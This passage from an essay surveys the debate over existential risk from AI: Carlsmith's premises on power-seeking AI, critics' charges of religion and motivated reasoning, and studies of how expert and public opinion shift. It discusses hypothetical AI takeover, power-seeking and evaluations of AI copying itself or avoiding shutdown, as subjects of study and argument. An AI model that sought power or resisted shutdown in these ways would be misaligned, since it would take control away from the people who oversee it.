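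The order matters because people can correct a weak system. A cleaning robot that smashed vases to get at the dust would sell badly, so a company would have to teach it what people value before it would be a useful product. Garfinkel also observed that machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters although nobody could specify either skill precisely. He saw no clear reason why human preferences should be much harder to learn.

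Developments since 2018 have mostly supported Garfinkel. AI has improved very quickly, but through a series of models that people could use and study, and those models learned a great deal about human preferences from text. In one respect, though, current practice is closer to Bostrom's story than Garfinkel expected. Companies give a model broad abilities first and do most of the work on its behaviour afterwards. They can still correct the model many times, which the factory owner could not do, but whether those corrections are enough depends on whether the companies can see its faults.

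Garfinkel complained in 2018 that hardly any sceptical experts had written down, point by point, where they disagreed with the classic arguments. His own fullest criticism was a 158-minute interview. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI*, which introduces 80 minutes of video in response, reasonably objects that an interview is harder to analyse closely than a formal article.

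Some people who worried about AI had already stopped assuming a sudden jump. In his talk, Garfinkel referred listeners who doubted the jump to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, both of whom worked on risks from AI. Christiano's account of gradual loss of control, published in 2019, doesn't depend on a jump.

### Carlsmith's restatement

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated the case for risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gave each of his six premises a probability for the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. Garfinkel reviewed the report, and both the report and his review are on the reading list for his later interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*.

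| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do. | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems. | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that merely look attractive to use. | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in such ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% |
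| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Bostrom gave no figure in the book, but Davis judged from its tone that Bostrom thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 50%.

Carlsmith's argument allows for a sudden jump but doesn't require one. It also doesn't require a single dominant machine, since many systems could take power between them. The premise about incentives helps explain why competent people might use a system they don't fully trust, which the paperclip story doesn't explain. Carlsmith kept Convergence because he still thought power would help with many goals.

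Carlsmith's premise about difficulty answers Garfinkel's complaint most directly. It compares how hard it is to build a safe system with how hard it is to build one that people will want to use, rather than counting possible goals. In the robot example, this is the difference between getting all twenty settings right and getting only the fifteen that affect the marks. Lowering his 40% for this premise to 10% reduces the total to 1.3%, and raising it to 80% doubles the total to about 10%. Goertzel and Garfinkel could express their doubts in that number. Thorstad's doubt that machines could permanently defeat humanity belongs in the premise about permanent loss of power.

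By late 2026, companies were selling AI agents that make plans and were competing hard to improve them, so Carlsmith's premises about feasibility and incentives had arguably come true. The other four premises would still need their own evidence, but leaving them unchanged and setting these two to 100% would raise his original overall estimate from 5% to about 10%.

Garfinkel had warned about "justification drift", in which a community remains just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing. He thought this might be a sign of motivated reasoning. The move from Bostrom's argument to Carlsmith's is a change of this kind, but people also change their reasons when critics find mistakes in the old ones. One way to tell these apart is to check whether people become less confident when an argument they relied on gets weaker. Carlsmith's probabilities make this easier, because anyone who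 gives up a reason for one of his premises can be asked how much they have lowered its probability.

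## Arguments about the people on each side

Garfinkel suspected that motivated reasoning might keep people interested in AI risk after their original reasons had failed. Other critics made such complaints their main argument, and some of Bostrom's defenders made similar complaints about the critics. These complaints concern why people believe or doubt the six premises, and how believing them affects people's behaviour, so they don't directly address whether the premises are true.

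### AI risk as a religion

In a 2014 talk that Pinker and others responded to on Edge, the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier argued that technical people who reject traditional religion tend to recreate its superstitions. They replace the end of days with a threshold at which machines overtake people, and God with a superintelligence that will run the world. He thought the new religion served an elite, as some old ones had served their priests. Translation software, for instance, depends on new examples from millions of human translators, whom the software companies don't pay. He thought the companies could ignore these people's work because everyone imagined that a machine was translating on its own.

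Lanier may well be right about the translators, but a company can profit unfairly from a true belief. In his one argument about the danger itself, he imagined that anyone could print cheap little drones that kill people. He said it would hardly matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent them out, because the drones do the harm and society has to control them in any case. That is sensible advice about drones, but it helps less against the machine in Bostrom's Advantage premise, which might find a weapon that nobody had thought of controlling.

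The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the best-known version of the charge that belief in superintelligence resembles a religion in his October 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said that atheists could enjoy the comforts of faith by imagining that they would build God instead of believing in him from the start. He counted four ways in which superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal, and said that, like any religion, this one needed money. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* retold the talk approvingly in June 2026.

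Cegłowski also argued against the premises, and he had clearly studied them. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) praised him for laying out Bostrom's full argument well, apart from some minor mistakes. One was thinking that the argument needed every AI to want to improve itself, when Bostrom says only that self-improvement would help with many goals.

Most of Maciej Cegłowski's objections were comic comparisons. In one, he argued that Stephen Hawking, though far cleverer than a cat, could not talk it into a carrier, and that a superintelligence on a server might be equally unable to get people to do what it wanted. MIRI replied that people, unlike cats, follow chains of reasoning and accept money, and that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. The reply is right that people differ from cats in these ways, but it doesn't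 show that a machine could talk people into anything it liked.

Another of Cegłowski's objections supports Bostrom's case. He argued that people can't build a secure webcam, so they would never manage to write a flawless moral code for a machine that keeps rewriting itself, which is much the same as Bostrom's Misspecification premise. MIRI agreed that nobody should attempt such a code, and recommended giving machines limited tasks and making them easy to correct.

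### Visitors in funny robes

Cegłowski's more serious argument is that people should sometimes ignore an argument they can't answer. He imagined visitors in robes and beads who come to the door saying that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems irrefutable, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests a cult. Cegłowski called judging the case by such signs the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which judges the argument on its merits. He admitted that he was very easy to persuade and that late-night radio programmes about aliens used to frighten him on the drive home. He also cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man had believed one crackpot history after another until he noticed that they contradicted each other.

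MIRI answered that anyone relying on the outside view would reject every correct but unusual idea. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. MIRI said that a good argument works better against false claims than against true ones, and that "you sound like a cult" works equally well against both.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 strange and alarming predictions is true, and that a reader finds the case for a true one convincing 90% of the time. The more often the reader also finds the case for a false one convincing, the less they should trust that reaction.

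| False predictions that also convince the reader | Chance that a convincing prediction is true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 31% |

Someone as persuadable as Cegłowski says he is belongs in the top row and should learn almost nothing from being convinced. A reader gets to the bottom row by checking the steps of the argument. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the off switch, for instance, and doing so would usually expose a false result. There is no similar way to check how hard it would be for a superintelligence to overpower the world's governments. The outside view is therefore strongest against the parts of Bostrom's case that depend on his judgement.

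The figure of one in 200 is also open to dispute. Nobody alive could have seen a prediction of human extinction come true, so we would find that every past prediction had failed however great the danger had been. The figure would be higher if we compared Bostrom with people who took a new technology more seriously than the leading experts did. Dafoe and Russell give the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

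Cegłowski also objected to what the belief does to people. He said that powerful people in technology used the fear that a machine would take over the world to justify trying to take over first. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Later events support this objection. Altman and Musk had helped to found OpenAI the year before Cegłowski made it, partly because they feared what others might build, and OpenAI is now one of the companies competing to build the most powerful systems. But if fear of superintelligence makes people race to build it, they have less time to make it safe, so the objection also gives a reason to worry about AI risk.

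### A scaremonger's testimony

In a 2016 article on his own survey, Etzioni quoted an anonymous respondent who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI. The respondent's remark, which BioEdge reprinted, also said that Bostrom sees threats to humanity everywhere because his institute exists to find them. Dafoe and Russell complained that Etzioni was attacking Bostrom under the pretext of disputing his survey. Etzioni replied that he should not have quoted the comparison with Trump and had not meant to endorse it. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted.

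The comparison was only an insult, but the point about the institute was reasonable. If someone's job is to find threats, we should expect them to report some whether or not the threats are serious, so their alarm alone is weak evidence of danger. This matters much less when they have published their reasons than when we have to take their word. Bostrom gives reasons for most of his argument, but his remark that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than a benevolent one is an expert's hunch, and readers may fairly discount it because of his line of work.

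### Pinker on false alarms

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that warning people about hypothetical disasters can cause real ones. He said that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that the American government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Pinker also thought that constant talk of doom encourages fatalism.

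These examples show that a false alarm can do great harm, but they don't show that the alarm about AI is false. In both of Pinker's cases, better information about the other side's weapons would have helped, which is a reason to investigate alarming claims thoroughly. Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk, also objected that Pinker conflated specialists studying a danger with campaigners frightening the public about it. Pinker's examples count mostly against the campaigning.

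Torres published a long critique of Pinker's chapter and a shorter attack in Salon. Torres accused Pinker of arguing against straw men, citing journalism when scholarship was available, and quoting people out of context. Pinker replied in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in January 2019.

One of the disputed quotations came from the writer Eric Zencey, who had observed that there is "seduction in apocalyptic thinking" because it makes a person's life seem historically important. Zencey believes that an environmental catastrophe is approaching. He told Pinker that he had warned about the seduction, but "that doesn't make it wrong." Pinker agreed, and said he had quoted Zencey because the phrase was apt and had never claimed that Zencey thought fears of apocalypse were groundless.

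That is a fair defence of the quotation, since people often borrow a good line from an opponent. It works less well for Stuart Russell, whom Pinker had listed among AI researchers who were not alarmed. Pinker pointed out that the article he cited also contained "reasons for optimism" and five ways of managing the risks. But someone can propose ways to manage a risk and still be alarmed by it. Readers would take Pinker's list as evidence of what experts think, so getting Russell's opinion right mattered more than getting Zencey's right.

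Pinker and Torres also attacked each other's motives. Torres suggested that Pinker might have hidden errors on purpose. Pinker wrote that Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, was trying to make a career out of warning about AI, so *Enlightenment Now* posed "an existential threat to Phil Torres's career". By the same reasoning, one could dismiss Pinker's reply because he had a bestseller to defend.

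### Sceptics as deniers

Bostrom's defenders often said that the critics had not read him. Some critics, such as Davis and Cegłowski, clearly had. Others probably hadn't, but a more charitable explanation for their mistakes is that they were responding to newspaper stories. Brockman, introducing Lanier's talk, says that news reports about Musk and Hawking prompted it, and Lanier discusses those two and not Bostrom. In his article for the World Economic Forum, Muehlhauser had to explain that he was not worried about an AI that would suddenly "wake up" and want to wipe people out. Many more people had heard that story than had read Bostrom's book, so critics who refuted it did their readers a service, and were wrong only if they thought they had also refuted Bostrom.

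Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was less charitable. In his 2021 survey of scepticism, he modelled his definitions on those used for climate change, defining AI risk denial as "unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He accepted that "skepticism" is a fairer word for doubt about future superintelligence, since nobody can yet test such a system. He sorted the doubters into types, including people from other fields, AI researchers who don't specialise in safety, professional sceptics, people who haven't read the literature, and people whose income depends on AI.

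Pinker had already objected to this vocabulary when Torres used it. He said that the word "denialism" gets its force from climate science, where 97% of scientists accept that climate change is real, whereas the threat from AI is hypothetical and most AI researchers dismiss it. He overstated the researchers' confidence, but he was right that the two cases differ, since climate scientists have a century of temperature records.

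Yampolskiy's appeal to consensus is also partly circular, because the consensus is that of the AI safety community, which people mostly join because they think AI is dangerous. Elsewhere in the paper he rejects appeals to majority opinion among AI researchers, arguing that two and two would not make five even if every mathematician thought so. That argument is correct, but it also applies to majority opinion among safety researchers.

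Yampolskiy was sometimes careless about the people he classified. He listed "alchemists" among the insults that sceptics use against safety researchers, citing Cegłowski's talk. But Cegłowski had compared *everyone's* understanding of the mind to alchemy, and had praised the alchemists as diligent chemists who asked good questions. Yampolskiy also named several of Cegłowski's arguments, said they were too weak to describe, and left it to others to answer them.

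His point about money is stronger. Tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and someone with stock options in an AI company has a similar reason to find its product harmless. This is a good reason to discount a company's unsupported assurances, but financial interest does not reliably predict people's views. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may have been exaggerating for publicity, but in that case a financial interest in AI can lead people either to play down the danger or to overstate it.

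### People who stop listening

Yampolskiy's remedy for scepticism is education. He writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. If so, agreement among people who have studied the subject would seem to be good evidence that they are right. The economist Philip Trammell explained why it may not be, in a blog post that Noosphere89 (2025) quotes in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*

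Trammell supposes that people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and that each person judges each argument to be somewhat stronger or weaker than it is. Those who find the first round unconvincing leave. The rest raise objections, hear a second round in reply, and again either stay or leave. After several rounds, nearly everyone still listening believes the claim.

If 1,000 readers start a three-step argument and the doubtful half leave at each step, 125 will finish it. A survey of people who know the whole argument would find that all 125 accept it. But it would exclude the 875 who left, many of whom might have remained unconvinced even after hearing the rest.

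| Readers who accept each step | Left after one step | Left after two | Left after three | Agreement among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 160 | 64 | 100% |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 | 100% |
| 60% | 600 | 360 | 216 | 100% |

The last column is the same in every row, so we can't use it to judge whether the argument is good. The column before it is more useful. If each step of a sound argument convinces 60% of readers and each step of an unsound one convinces 40%, more than three times as many people reach the end of the sound argument. We therefore learn more from the share of people convinced among those who started the argument than among those who finished it.

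Long arguments can mislead believers further. Suppose an argument has ten steps and only a fifth of the remaining readers leave at each. Of 1,000 readers, about 107 reach the end. Each can truthfully say that any particular sceptic rejected a step that 80% of the people who considered it accepted. They will feel very secure, although nearly nine in ten readers rejected the argument at some step.

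Critics tended to object to different steps of Bostrom's argument. Searle objected to the idea of a machine with motives, Deutsch to fixed goals, and Thorstad to the speed of improvement. But Trammell's model fits them only roughly, because Davis, Garfinkel and Thorstad all went on to examine other parts of the argument after finding one they doubted. People who know the argument well are therefore far from full agreement about it.

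People who discussed the post drew different lessons from it. Raemon, a commenter, had become more worried about AI over four years, partly from reading the critics, who did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that this was some evidence, but thought the selection effect made it weak, because if doubters leave early, they will write poor objections to the later steps whether or not those steps are sound. Noosphere89 also quoted a harsher version of the point by 1a3orn, who compares the process to fraudulent emails whose obviously implausible story drives away sceptical recipients at the start, so the fraudster never has to deal with them. Similarly, a weak early step could drive away the people who would have criticised the later ones well, even if everyone involved was honest.

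### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested one part of Yampolskiy's explanation, the claim that doubters don't know the literature. He emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, all with experience in machine learning and most of them academics.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name, while 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. People who knew more of the terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

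Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. On Trammell's account, scepticism would instead cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find the idea of dangerous AI silly have no reason to learn its terminology. The association is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People can also know the idea without knowing its name, since 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

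To test whether reading changes people's opinions, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages. Three warned about technology, including Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading is also much less than the education Yampolskiy recommends.

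### An evening at Harvard

A public event with Nate Soares, one of the most worried people in the field, had a larger effect. Soares, now MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

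The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine becoming more worried and none less worried. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two became less worried and none more worried.

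This is what we would expect if people change their minds mainly when they first encounter an argument. It is weaker evidence of how ordinary people would respond, because this audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their starting estimate was already ten times the 5% median that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. There was also no comparison group that heard a sceptic, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits.

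### An argument about music

AI Impacts tried something closer to Trammell's imagined experiment, in which people hear an argument whether or not it appeals to them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the largest. AI Impacts found them through Positly, which recruits people for online studies. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a substantial loss of power, read one argument, and then estimated again.

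In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates of the risk, seven raised them and twelve did not change them, although many who became less worried had called the argument fairly compelling. In the largest poll, AI Impacts left out the counterarguments. 20% of respondents raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them, and the average estimate rose by little more than one percentage point.

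The second result is weaker than it sounds. About 100 people went up and 75 went down, and if all 175 had tossed coins, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. For the first poll, the figure is about 1%. The counterarguments therefore seem to have had more influence than the arguments, perhaps because people read them last and saw no reply. This should worry both sides, since whoever gets the last word may have an advantage whether or not they are right.

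One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It raised participants' estimates less than most of the real arguments, yet participants rated it the third most compelling, so the ratings are probably a poor measure of the arguments' quality. An appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter on the results suggested that people who deferred to the experts would have become less worried, because the appeal mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while the participants' own average was 24%.

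### Two groups that heard each other out

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, dealt with the problem of early leavers by recruiting people from both sides and keeping them talking, a method it calls adversarial collaboration. The 22 participants formed a worried group of specialists and a sceptical group that included two specialists but was mostly "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The participants spent many hours reading, debating and looking for the sources of their disagreement.

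Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The sceptics had studied the case for concern at length and were still unconvinced, which is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's faith in education. But the institute had chosen both groups for their existing views, so the result doesn't show what people with no opinion would have concluded from the same material. Superforecasters have also earned their reputations mostly on questions resolved within months, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

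The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing a disaster in the next thousand years, and the worried group gave it 40%. This question covered a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in population or in human well-being. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore concerned how soon AI could do such harm and how much people would do to prevent it in the meantime.
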